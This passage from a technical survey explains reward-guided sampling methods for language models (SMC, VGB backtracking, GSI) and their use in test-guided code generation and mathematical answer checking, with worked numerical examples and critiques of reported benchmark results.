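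Procedures that use the same number of drafts can require different amounts of computation. A critic that processes the whole draft from scratch after each of ten equal steps handles 5.5 times as many tokens as one that processes only the finished answer. Storing the critic's intermediate results, as RAD does, avoids most of this extra computation.

### Keeping the drafts different

Resampling reduces variety even when the critic scores all drafts equally. If 32 drafts have equal weights, any two of them have the same parent with probability 1/32 in each round. After 50 rounds, the probability that two drafts share an ancestor is 1 − (31/32)^50 = 0.80. Drafts with a shared ancestor have the same text up to the point where they separated. Most of the final drafts may therefore give the same answer only because they inherited the same opening.

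Metropolis–Hastings moves can make the copies different again. After resampling, the system picks a random point in a draft and has the base model rewrite everything after it to the same length. It replaces the old version with the new one with probability

min(1, V(new version) / V(old version))

and otherwise keeps the old version. If the old version scores 0.6, the system accepts a rewrite scoring 0.3 half the time and one scoring 0.1 a sixth of the time. It always accepts a rewrite that scores at least as high as the old version.

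The base model's probabilities cancel out of this formula. The sampler should produce each draft with probability proportional to its base probability times its score. The base model already proposes new endings according to their base probabilities, so the acceptance rule depends only on the scores. The moves therefore replace duplicate text without changing the intended distribution.

The moves can require generating more text than the drafts contain. If a 500-token answer has ten equal steps and the system tries one move per draft after each step, it rewrites an average of 1,375 tokens per draft. Limiting the rewrite to the last block or two generates far fewer tokens but leaves the shared openings in place. Late in a difficult answer, most rewrites may score far below the original, in which case the system rejects nearly all of them and the duplicates remain. The moves also rely on the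 critic's scores, so they cannot correct its errors.

### Why longer answers need more drafts

Plain SMC is biased towards the base model even if the critic is perfect. In the A/B example, the target opens with A 40% of the time. If SMC uses only one draft, there is no other draft to resample from, so the output opens with A 80% of the time, as it would without guidance. With exact values and one round of resampling, the share of outputs that open with A changes as follows.

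| Drafts | Outputs opening with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 32 | 42% |
| Target | 40% |

The bias arises because the sampler divides each draft's weight by the total, so a draft's chance of being kept depends on the other drafts. If every draft begins with A, the sampler keeps A despite its low value.

Such biases can build up over many steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect critic and coverage ratios of at most 2 at every step, the number of drafts may have to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of steps to keep the sampling error small. Token reweighting with the same critic would sample exactly with a single draft.

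They remove this flaw by adding rejection steps. The sampler picks a current draft at random, extends it, and accepts the extension with probability

V(new) / (η · V(old))

where η is at least the largest factor by which the score can rise in one step. It repeats this until it has N accepted drafts. In the example, η = 0.6/0.20 = 3, so the sampler always accepts B and accepts A with probability 1/6. Since the base model proposes A 80% of the time and B 20%, the accepted drafts open with A 40% of the time, even if N is 1.

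Each accepted extension takes about η proposals, or three in this case. A critic whose score can jump fiftyfold would require about 50 proposals at every step. For SMC with rejection steps, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

(1/√N) · Σ √(chi-squared divergence at each step)

which is zero for a perfect critic. If the divergence at each of H steps is at most 1/H², the bound is 1/√N for any length.

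Another way to remove the bias is to accept or reject whole SMC runs. The system multiplies the average weights from each round and accepts the run's output with probability proportional to the product. In the example with one draft, a run that opens with B has six times the weight of one that opens with A, which again gives the correct 40–60 split. If every critic score is within a fixed factor of the true value, the sampling error falls exponentially with the number of drafts, N, instead of in proportion to 1/√N. However, the proof requires a number of drafts that grows with the fourth power of that factor.

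With an imperfect critic, some dependence on length is unavoidable for methods that never look ahead, meaning that they choose which drafts to keep at each step without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues construct tasks where no step has a coverage ratio above 2 and the critic is always within a factor of about 20 of the truth. For H steps, they show that

log H / (4 log log H)

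drafts are not enough when H is large. A set of outputs that makes up at least half of the target distribution can then appear with probability below H^(−1/5).

The formula gives only 1.3 drafts for a million steps, so it can't be used to choose how many drafts to run. It does show that the required number keeps growing with length. The existing theorems guarantee success only with far more drafts, and the number actually needed between these two limits is unknown.

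### Backtracking with VGB

VGB, the backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, takes a single draft on a random walk through the tree of all possible prefixes. Adding a token leads to a branch, and deleting the last one leads back towards the root. VGB chooses each move in proportion to these weights:

- deleting the last token has weight V(prefix)
- adding a particular token has weight p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token)

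With a perfect critic, the weights for adding a token sum to V(prefix), which is also the weight for deleting one, so the walk deletes its last token half the time. If the critic scores a prefix at 0.3 but its extensions average 0.05, the probability of deletion is 0.3/0.35, or 86%. VGB can therefore use a critic that recognises mistakes one step late.

The walk visits finished outputs in the right proportions because moves that add a token balance moves that delete it. Multiplying a prefix's base probability by its weight for adding a token gives p(prefix + token) · V(prefix + token), and multiplying the longer prefix's base probability by its weight for deleting that token gives the same number. Because of this symmetry, the long-run share of time the walk spends at each prefix is proportional to the sum of these numbers over that prefix's connections.

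A finished output x connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so in the long run the walk visits x in proportion to p(x) · V(x). If V(x) is the exact reward, these are the target proportions. Errors in the prefix scores can still slow the walk, and a prefix score of zero can make correct outputs unreachable.

The main disadvantage is the number of moves. With a perfect critic, the draft is equally likely to grow or shrink at each move, so it takes H² moves on average to reach H tokens. A 500-token answer would need 250,000 sequential moves. Splitting the answer into ten blocks of 50 tokens reduces this to about 100 moves, but with eight candidate blocks per move, the base model writes as much text as 80 complete answers contain.

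Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, VGB gets close to the target in a number of moves that grows with H² · (1 + ε)⁴. The walk may end at an unfinished prefix and have to be rerun, which raises the total to the order of H³, although a known modification brings it back to H². Golowich and colleagues note that SMC with whole-run rejection has essentially the same guarantee but can run in H parallel rounds.

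VGB can also work without a trained critic. In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, write 32-token sentences without the letter e. Only 6 of 10,000 unguided samples met this constraint. Instead of using a trained critic, they scored each prefix 0 if it contained an e and α^k otherwise, where k is the number of tokens left and α is a constant below 1.

If the permitted next tokens have total base probability q, this score makes the walk delete a token with probability α/(α + q). At α = 0.2, this is 18% when q is 0.9 and 95% when q is 0.01, so the walk quickly leaves dead ends. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking. Masking can also get stuck when nearly all likely tokens contain an e. In a 16-token version of the test, one masked draft took 148,251 steps.

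### Testing VGB on brackets and Python

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished output instead of after a fixed number of moves. This saves time, but their proofs do not cover it, so the experiments do not test the theorem directly.

The bracket experiment used a small language model trained on balanced sequences of round and square brackets, 80% of them square. When given an opening of 16 round brackets, the model rarely completed it correctly. The critic was trained on 10,000 completions of this opening, and each method generated 3,000 completions. None of the methods in the following table could call the true checker.

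| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 blocks of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

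Block best-of-N was the most accurate but kept producing the same few answers. VGB was nearly as accurate, and its answers were far more varied. Adding momentum to VGB makes its walk less likely to change direction, which cut the number of steps by about 80%. Step counts are only a rough measure of computation, because one step of token reweighting or VGB scores every possible next token.

A separate analysis of token reweighting suggests that backtracking helped because VGB can delete a mistake before it has written the rest of the sequence. The first mistake was usually at the 4th, 5th, 6th or 8th of the 17 tokens, and the critic's average score dropped soon afterwards.

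With an exact checker, rejection sampling would be a strong alternative to VGB on this task. At a pass rate of 2.8%, it needs about 36 draws of 17 tokens, or 607 steps, and every answer it accepts is correct. VGB's advantage should be larger for long outputs if the pass rate falls exponentially with length, because the number of steps VGB needs grows roughly quadratically when the critic is reasonably accurate.

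Rohatgi and colleagues also let VGB and token reweighting use the true checker at the last token, and compared how closely each matched the target on 12 difficult openings. They measured the error in the positions of opening brackets. VGB's error was lower on every opening, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for token reweighting. VGB used fewer steps than rejection sampling on 10 of the 12, with averages of 416 and 604. The momentum version was faster, but it matched the target only about as well as token reweighting.

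In the Python experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote a test case for a function that appends an item to a list. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the critic on completions of 50,000 prompts and again used the true checker at the end. They then compared 1,000 valid test cases from each method with samples from the target. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token reweighting, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors if the measurements are independent. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and the number of distinct test cases.

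VGB produced valid test cases more often than token reweighting when the critic averaged the base model's internal representations of all the tokens written so far, but not when the critic used only the last token's representation. Both tasks involve short outputs and small models, so they provide little evidence about how useful VGB is for long programs.

### Drafting with a smaller model

Generating many candidates with a large base model is slow. Speculative decoding speeds up ordinary generation by having a smaller model propose several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. Geuter and colleagues combine this idea with soft best-of-N in Guided Speculative Inference (GSI), which builds an answer one reasoning step at a time.

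The small model writes n candidates for the next step, and a process reward model gives each a reward r. GSI then picks one in proportion to

exp(r/β) · p_large(step) / p_small(step)

The ratio of probabilities corrects for the difference between the small model and the large one. For example, a step gets a quarter of the weight if the small model is four times as likely to write it as the large model. GSI adds the selected step to the answer if r + β · log(p_large/p_small) reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the large model writes n candidates, and soft best-of-N selects one of them.

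GSI saves time because the large model can compute the probability of an existing step in one pass, but needs a pass for every token to write one. Suppose that writing and scoring the small model's candidates takes 40% as long as generating the step with the large model, and GSI accepts the result 70% of the time. The average step then takes 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 times as long as with the large model alone, a saving of 30%. If GSI accepted only 40% of the results, it would save nothing.

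For a single step without the threshold, Geuter and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exponential target is at most ε if

n ≥ ((χ² + 1) · exp(2R/β) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the large model from the small one and R is the largest reward. With χ² = 1, R = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 1,030 candidates per step, far too many for most uses. Sampling each step well also does not guarantee that complete answers follow the intended target, because GSI rescales the weights separately at every step. This would be harmless only if exp(r/β) were proportional to the true value of each prefix.

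Geuter and colleagues tested GSI on five sets of mathematics and science questions, using up to 500 questions from each and three random seeds. They paired a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. GSI was more accurate than both soft best-of-N with the small model and an earlier method that accepts the small model's steps based on reward alone. In some settings it also beat soft best-of-N with the large model, while reducing total time by up to 28%.

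The largest saving is 28%, so a builder should generally expect less. GSI also requires keeping three models in memory, including a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Geuter and colleagues did not compare GSI with ordinary speculative decoding followed by selection, arguing that speculative decoding becomes inefficient when generating many candidates at once.

### Matching the procedure to the task

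In the following table, H is the number of steps in an answer.

| Procedure | Requirement | Cost | Parallelism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Reward on finished outputs, largest possible weight | 1/pass rate answers on average with a 0/1 reward | High in batches | Very long runs when passes are rare |
| Best-of-N | Reward on finished outputs | N answers | Full | No pass among the N |
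| Token reweighting | Critic for every token | One answer plus scores for the candidate tokens | Only across candidate tokens | Critic errors accumulate |
| Block selection | Critic at block ends | Text of B answers plus a score per block | Within each block | No good candidate at one step, or little variety |
| SMC | Critic at each step | N answers plus a score per draft and step | Across drafts | Copies of one draft take over |
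| SMC with rejection steps | Critic with a known limit on how fast scores rise | About η times plain SMC | Across proposals | Most proposals rejected |
| VGB | Critic at each step, preferably an exact final reward | About H² moves | Little | Too slow for long answers |
| GSI | Process reward model, small and large language models | Small-model candidates plus some large-model ones | Across candidates | Small model's steps often rejected |

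If an exact checker is available and the pass rate is above one or two per cent, rejection sampling or best-of-N is usually sensible. Best-of-N suits users who need a fast reply and have spare hardware, while rejection sampling in batches generates less text overall. Neither method relies on a critic that could be wrong, and the builder can use the measured pass rate to estimate in advance how many draws will be needed.

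Token reweighting makes sense when most of the base model's outputs are nearly acceptable and the critic can detect a bad token immediately, as in toxicity filtering. Block selection is better when partial text becomes meaningful only at the end of a line or reasoning step. Block best-of-N is a good option for finding one right answer if the critic ranks candidates well.

SMC is useful when passing outputs are too rare for best-of-N and the critic can distinguish good drafts from bad ones well before they are finished. It also suits tasks that need varied outputs in roughly the right proportions, though the builder should then monitor how many different ancestors the drafts still have. Rejection steps are worth adding if the critic is accurate and its scores change gradually.

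VGB suits short answers, or longer ones with a few large steps, when mistakes become visible late and the user can wait. GSI is worth trying when a large base model accounts for most of the running time and a much smaller model often generates steps to which the large one also assigns high probability.

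## Guiding code generation with tests

Most automatic checks on code need a complete program, but block selection, SMC and VGB have to compare unfinished ones. Anyone using these methods therefore has to decide which checks to run during generation and how to score a draft that does not run yet.

### When each check can run

| Check | Earliest useful point | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
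| Parsing | After any token with an incremental parser, otherwise at the end of a statement | Everything except whether the code is well formed |
| Type checking | End of a statement or function, once the names in it have definitions | Wrong logic with the right types |
| Compiling | Complete file or module | Runtime errors and wrong results |
| Example tests | Complete function or program | Cases the examples leave out |
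| Model-written tests | Complete function or program, once a model has written the tests | The same, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Hidden tests | After the system has submitted its answer | Cases outside the hidden suite |

An incremental parser tracks which tokens the grammar allows next, so it can accept an unfinished line. In Python, compiling catches few errors that parsing misses, but compilers for languages such as Java and Rust also check types, so they reject many faulty programs before any test runs.

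Example tests come with the problem, usually as a few inputs with their expected outputs. A fair evaluation keeps the hidden tests out of the search. *GraphAHA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores candidates during the search by the fraction of public tests they pass and uses the hidden tests only for the final evaluation. Many real tasks have no tests. *ReMCTS* (2026), which describes a tree search for code, includes a setting without tests, where the search has to rely on other evidence, such as static checks.

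### Scoring an unfinished program

A prefix often stops in the middle of an expression. Even when it parses, it may have no `return` statement yet, and a Python function without one returns `None`. Such a prefix fails nearly every test even if all its lines are correct.

The usual solution is to let the base model complete the draft and then test the result. This is the lookahead described earlier, with a test suite as the checker. A single greedy completion takes less compute than several sampled ones but shows only how one typical ending performs.

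Another option is to make the draft itself runnable. In *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025) first try to parse the draft. If that fails, they add Python's `pass` statement, which does nothing, to the last line, so that `for x in xs:` becomes a valid empty loop. If the code still does not parse, they remove lines from the end until it does. Running the resulting program can reveal a crash or a wrong intermediate value, but its test results mean little while part of the code is missing.

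Syntax checks give the earliest signal, but also the weakest. If 95% of the base model's programs parse, discarding the rest raises the pass rate by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Syntax checks help more when the base model is weak or the programming language is rare.

A system can also generate a longer program function by function and test each function before starting the next. Suppose a program has three functions of equal length, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete draft is then right 2.7% of the time, so filtering takes 37 drafts on average. Testing each function separately takes an average of 3.3 attempts per function, which is the same amount of text as 3.3 complete drafts. However, this method requires tests for every function, and users rarely supply them for internal helpers. The system also has to decide in advance what each function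 receives and returns.

### From test results to copies of a draft

Suppose the task is to write `running_max(xs)`, which returns the largest value so far at each position in a list. The user supplies three tests:

- `[3, 1, 4]` should give `[3, 3, 4]`
- `[-2, -5]` should give `[-2, -2]`
- `[]` should give `[]`

SMC has four drafts, each with one line written. The base model completes each draft twice, and the system runs the tests on all eight programs. The last three columns of the table show each draft's share of the total weight under three scoring rules, with β = 0.25 for the exponential ones.

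| First line of the draft | Tests passed by the two completions | Average fraction passed | Exponential, fraction passed | Exponential, all tests or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `best = 0` | 2 and 2 | 29% | 23% | 3% |
| `best = xs[0]` | 2 and 2 | 29% | 23% | 3% |
| `best = float("-inf")` | 3 and 1 | 29% | 47% | 90% |
| `out = sorted(xs)` | 1 and 1 | 14% | 6% | 3% |

Starting the maximum at 0 gives wrong results for negative numbers, and reading `xs[0]` crashes on the empty list. The third draft can be completed correctly, but one of its completions stores each maximum before updating it and passes only the empty-list test. Sorting also passes only that test.

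Weighting drafts by the average fraction of tests passed gives the one draft with a fully correct completion no more weight than two drafts that already contain a mistake. The exponential target favours that draft because it exponentiates each result before averaging, so one fully correct completion counts for more than two nearly correct ones.

All four drafts started from the same empty prefix, so they have the same previous score, and dividing by it does not change their shares. With systematic resampling, the third draft gets one or two of the four places if its share is 47%, and three or four if its share is 90%. The base model then extends each copy separately.

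One completion has already passed all three tests, so a user who trusts them and needs only one program could stop here.

### Running the tests safely and consistently

Generated programs sometimes loop forever, so every run needs a time limit. *Sampling for Quality*, by Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, uses a limit of five seconds. If 16 drafts have two completions each and all 32 programs loop, one round of testing takes 160 seconds on a single processor. A shorter limit reduces the wait but may reject correct programs that are slow. On a busy machine, the same program may pass on one run and time out on the next. Limiting processor time as well as elapsed time makes the results more consistent.

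Generated code is also untrusted, because it can delete files, fill the memory or open network connections, even by accident. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran it only in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. A sandbox should have no network access, a memory limit and a temporary file system that is deleted after each run, so that files left by one draft cannot change the result of the next. The expected outputs should stay outside the sandbox, where the generated program cannot read them.

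Some tests have random outcomes because they depend on timing, random numbers or the order of items in an unordered collection. A correct draft can then fail by chance, and with a 0/1 reward and one completion per step, a single failure removes it. Fixing the random seeds, rerunning failed tests and applying the smoothing described earlier all help. Storing the results for each program saves time but makes a random failure permanent.

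Partial credit gives the sampler some guidance before any draft passes every test, but some tests are more informative than others. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a program that always returns `False` may pass half of them. A reasonable design is to score unfinished drafts by the fraction of tests they pass, then divide out those scores in the final round and require drafts to pass every test.

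### CodeRL and planning-guided decoding

*CodeRL* (2022) used test results both to train a model and to guide its output. During training, a program received a reward of −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and 1 if it passed them all. A sampler that used these rewards would need the exponential target because some are negative. At β = 0.5, a program that runs but fails a test would get 4.1 times the weight of one that does not compile, and a program that passes every test would get 13.5 times the weight of one that runs but fails a test.

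To solve a new problem, CodeRL generates 200 programs and runs the example tests. If some pass, a critic estimates the chance of success after each token of these programs. CodeRL keeps each program up to the token with the highest estimate, or up to an earlier token where the critic estimates that failure is more likely than success. The model then rewrites the rest, to find programs that also pass the hidden tests. If no program passes the example tests, the critic selects the most promising one, and a separate model tries to repair it using the error type.

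The developers tested this procedure with a 770-million-parameter model on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three difficulty levels. The share of problems solved by at least one of 1,000 programs rose from 17.8% to 19.4% with rewriting, and to 21.0% when repair was added. The share solved by a single program, chosen from the 1,000 with the help of the example tests, rose only from 7.7% to 8.5%, because the system often generated a correct program but could not identify it.

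The critic may also have been poorly suited to scoring prefixes, because it was trained on one outcome per complete program but scores every token during generation. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) criticises this mismatch, which resembles the one that Rashid and colleagues found in reward models for text. The critic's training data also included human-written solutions, so a high score may partly reflect how well a person would have finished the program.

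Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, replaced the trained critic with completed programs and a tree search. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow existing branches from the empty program, preferring those with high scores, high base-model probabilities or few visits, until reaching a prefix with no branches.
2. Add the three most probable next tokens as branches.
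3. Complete the prefix greedily and run the public tests.
4. Pass the fraction of tests passed back along the path, where each branch keeps the best result so far.

Scoring a branch by its best result instead of its average suits a search for one good program. It would be wrong for sampling from the target distribution, because a branch with one lucky success would score as highly as one that nearly always succeeds.

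The table below gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen program passed all private tests, which the search could not use. The base model was a version of GPT-2 trained on APPS, and every method except beam search could generate up to 256 completions per problem. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Method | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
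|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no tests | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sampling and filtering | 13.8 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| SMC | 11.7 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Planning-guided decoding | 13.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement over beam search came from using tests at all, and planning added little beyond filtering. Of the 165 CodeContests problems, planning solved eight and filtering solved six. On the introductory APPS problems, programs from planning passed 26.7% of tests on average, compared with 25.2% for filtering, but fewer of them passed every test, which is a risk of giving partial credit.

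SMC's weak result may be due to its settings. It kept 200 drafts, so if every draft needs a new completion, a budget of 256 covers little more than one round of scoring. Reusing earlier completions makes the budget last longer, but fewer drafts might have worked better.

The same kind of reuse sped up planning-guided decoding. If a new prefix lies on the path of an earlier greedy completion, completing it greedily again gives the same program. Zhang and colleagues stored completed programs and the model's token predictions, which cut the time for 100 problems from 2,206 to 1,312 seconds.

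The evaluation gave the search more tests than most users would supply. Zhang and colleagues guided the search with half of each APPS problem's tests, and APPS problems have about 21 tests on average, according to CodeRL's developers. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a model write the tests. Planning still solved more problems than beam search, so the model-written tests were of some use, but beam search is a weak baseline because it uses no tests.

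### Test-guided search since 2025

Lavon and colleagues give the base model a record of what happened when the code ran, instead of reducing the result to a number. At the start of each line, their system generates several possible continuations, makes them runnable and executes them on the tests. It then adds the execution traces, which list the variables' values and any errors, to the prompt. The new probability of a token is proportional to

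p(token) · (p(token | traces) / p(token))^γ

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. At γ = 2, a token that becomes twice as probable with the traces gets four times its original weight. The ratio has the same place as the ratio of values in the exact next-token rule, but it depends on how the traces affect the model's predictions, and nothing ensures that it matches the chance of success.

With DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, the system solved 96.6% of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and 58.2% of CodeContests. The MBPP figure probably overstates how well the programs would do on new inputs. The system tries different settings until it finds a program that passes, and Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the three tests in each MBPP prompt are also used for grading. On MBPP-ET, a version with extended tests, it solved 73.0%.

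Other systems search over complete programs instead of tokens or lines. At each step, GraphAHA can write a new program, write a plan, turn a plan into code or repair a program using its test results. It chooses among these actions with Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each action from a distribution based on past scores and takes the action with the highest draw. If an action starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then earns scores of 0.5 and 1, its distribution has a mean of 2.5/4, or 0.625. An action with few past scores has a wide distribution, so the system still tries it occasionally.

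When two search paths produce programs that differ only in comments and layout, GraphAHA merges the paths and shares the test result. Li and colleagues compared it with AB-MCTS, an earlier tree search, using two models on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, another set of competitive programming problems. When each system submitted one program chosen with the public tests, GraphAHA's solve rate was 4.1 percentage points higher on average. Both systems had the same number of model calls, but a call could produce a short plan or a long program, so their total computation may have differed.

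Better tests can also help choose among finished programs. *S* (2025) describes a system that generates programs in parallel, debugs them and has a language model write inputs on which two candidates should behave differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, create inputs with a fuzzer, a program that automatically varies inputs to reach different parts of the code, and compare how the candidates behave. This requires no existing tests or further model calls. A difference in output proves that at least one of the two programs is wrong, but not which one, and the comparison misses mistakes that both programs share.

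For programs with a formal specification, a verifier can sometimes replace the tests. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes VerMCTS, which applies a logical verifier to partial programs at each node of a search tree. This means not every draft has to be completed, but someone has to write the specification first.

### SMC with lookahead on HumanEval

*Sampling for Quality* evaluates its sampler on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. The sampler runs 16 drafts and extends each by 64 tokens at a time. It raises the base model's next-token probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, which strongly favours likely tokens. It weights the drafts using unit tests and a syntax score with a weight of 0.3.

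When the weights become too uneven, the sampler resamples the drafts and looks for duplicates with low rewards. It tries twice to rewrite the last block of each duplicate. Each time, it generates two lookahead continuations of the old version and two of the new one, then uses a Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide which version to keep. Lookahead therefore affects only these rewrites, not the main weights.

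The following table gives pass@1, the share of problems solved by the single answer a system submits.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.415 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 0.524 | 0.512 | 0.427 |
| Best-of-N | 0.609 | 0.512 | 0.433 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 0.756 | 0.604 | 0.487 |
| SMC without lookahead | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.628 |
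| SMC with lookahead | 0.878 | 0.854 | 0.781 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 0.561 | 0.537 | 0.524 |

The best-supported finding is that lookahead and rewriting together improve SMC. The full method did better with all three models than a version without lookahead or rewriting that used the same tests, number of drafts and block size. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 144 problems and the simpler version solved 129, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors if the results are independent. Because the simpler version leaves out both features, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

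The full method also generates more text, but the extra text does not seem to explain the whole gain. On 82 of the problems, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the number of drafts from 2 to 128. SMC without lookahead stopped improving at about 0.73, while the full method reached 0.94 with about 144,000 tokens per problem.

The comparison with best-of-N is much less informative because, in the experiment that varied the number of drafts, best-of-N chose the output with the highest probability under the base model, not the one that passed the most tests. The main table takes its best-of-N figures from earlier work on sampling without rewards, so they probably use the same ranking. The gap between 0.609 and 0.878 thus reflects the benefits of both having tests and using SMC.

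The results lack a comparison with ordinary drafts filtered by the same tests. If the base model had a 0.329 chance of solving each problem, 16 independent drafts would include a correct one 99.8% of the time, and exact tests would identify it. Real pass rates vary between problems, so the actual figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 0.878. Scalable Power Sampling, which favours outputs that already have high probability under the base model, reached 0.756 with Qwen2.5-7B without using tests, only 0.031 below SMC without lookahead.

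GRPO is a weak comparison for code because the model was trained on mathematics. Its score of 0.561 shows how much that training carried over to Python, but does not show how a model trained on programming problems with test rewards would do.

The paper also does not state whether the tests that guided the search differ from those that determined the score. If they were the same, 0.878 is the share of problems for which the search found a program that passes known tests, and the programs might do worse on new ones. Guiding the search with only the examples in the problem descriptions would reduce the overlap but not remove it, because these examples recur among HumanEval's hidden tests, according to Ahmadi and colleagues. A clean evaluation would exclude the shared tests from the final check.

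On MATH500, a process reward model guided the sampler in blocks of 512 tokens. In the table, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.0% with lookahead, 71.0% without it and 65.0% with best-of-N. The first score is 78.4% in the abstract, a difference of three problems out of 500. The abstract also claims that the method consistently outperforms GRPO, but with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO scored 78.5% on MATH500 and the guided model scored 78.2%.

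### Critics for individual steps of code

A trained critic could score a draft without completing it, but few critics are available for code. Ahmadi and colleagues looked for one with published weights, a declared licence and evidence that it can score the steps of a function. As of September 2026, they had found none that met all three conditions. AceCodeRM, CodeScaler and Themis-RM score only finished programs. CodePRM scores steps but has no declared licence. SWE-Shepherd, which judges the actions of agents working on whole code repositories, also has no declared licence. Missing licences are therefore part of the reason no critic qualified, and a builder who can get permission or train a critic has more options.

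Ahmadi and colleagues work with diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masked positions and fill in several at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares the drafts after each block of 32 tokens. They decided against using tests as the reward because completing every draft to test it would have multiplied the computation, and they would have needed to keep the guiding tests separate from the grading tests.

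The main experiments on code used the model's own confidence in its tokens as the weight. When Dream-7B used ordinary resampling on HumanEval, the 16 final drafts descended from an average of only 1.3 of the original 16. The new method raises very low weights to at least 1/16 of the highest and lets drafts keep unequal weights after resampling. With this method, the final drafts descended from an average of 4.7 originals, and the share of problems with at least one correct draft rose from 49.4% to 75.0%. Keeping descendants of more drafts is useful for code in general, because an early score is often a poor predictor of whether a program will work.

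On Python, they also tried Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the mathematics process reward model that Golowich and colleagues used. The table compares the two resampling methods when this critic sets the weights. The last column gives the results when the system submits the draft in which the diffusion model has the most confidence.

| Benchmark | Resampling | Problems with at least one correct draft | Problems solved by the submitted draft |
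|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Ordinary | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval | New method | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | Ordinary | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | New method | 60.4% | 41.5% |

Keeping more varied drafts again produced correct programs for more problems, but the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which programs were correct. The experiment compared two resampling methods that used the same critic, so it does not show whether a mathematics critic guides Python generation better than no critic. Anyone who wants to try such a critic on code should first run the prefix test described earlier, using completed programs and real test results in place of mathematical answers.

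## Guiding mathematical reasoning and proof

A user's new mathematics problem has no answer key, so a system can compare answers with a key during training and evaluation but not to guide its search. For mathematics in ordinary language, the system therefore relies on a critic trained on earlier, graded answers. If the problem and its solution are written in a formal language, a proof assistant can check each step during the search without a key.

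### Comparing answers with a key

Puri and colleagues use a typical program for comparing a model's answer with the reference answer. They prompt the model to put its final answer in a box, and a parser extracts the contents and tidies the formatting. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, then simplifies both answers. The program checks whether they have the same floating-point value and whether they are algebraically equivalent, so it can match 1/2 with 0.5 and (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1.

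Such a program can still reject a correct answer. The answer key may give an interval as (2, ∞) where the model writes x > 2, or the model may add a unit, list the solutions in another order or omit the box around the final answer. The numerical test can also accept a wrong answer, because 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16.

Even a low error rate can matter when two methods score about the same. Suppose a method solves 435 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and the program rejects 2% of its correct answers. The method loses about nine problems, or 1.7 percentage points, which is as large as some of the gains reported below. If wrongly rejected answers enter a critic's training data, the critic learns to give low scores to good reasoning whose answer has an unusual format. Reading a hundred rejected answers is a quick way to find the most common mismatches.

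A correct final answer can also come from wrong reasoning, as in the 16/64 example. Suppose 10% of the base model's solutions to a problem are sound, and 5% of the rest reach the right answer through luck or errors that cancel out. Of 1,000 solutions, a check of the final answer would accept 100 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, so 31% of the accepted solutions would be unsound. On a yes-or-no question, where about half of the unsound solutions reach the right answer, that share would be about 82%.

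Comparing answers also doesn't work for problems that require a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the rigorous checking of informal reasoning as an open research problem. Some researchers use systems that compare the steps with a reference proof, but these systems are not fully reliable either.

### Voting without a reward

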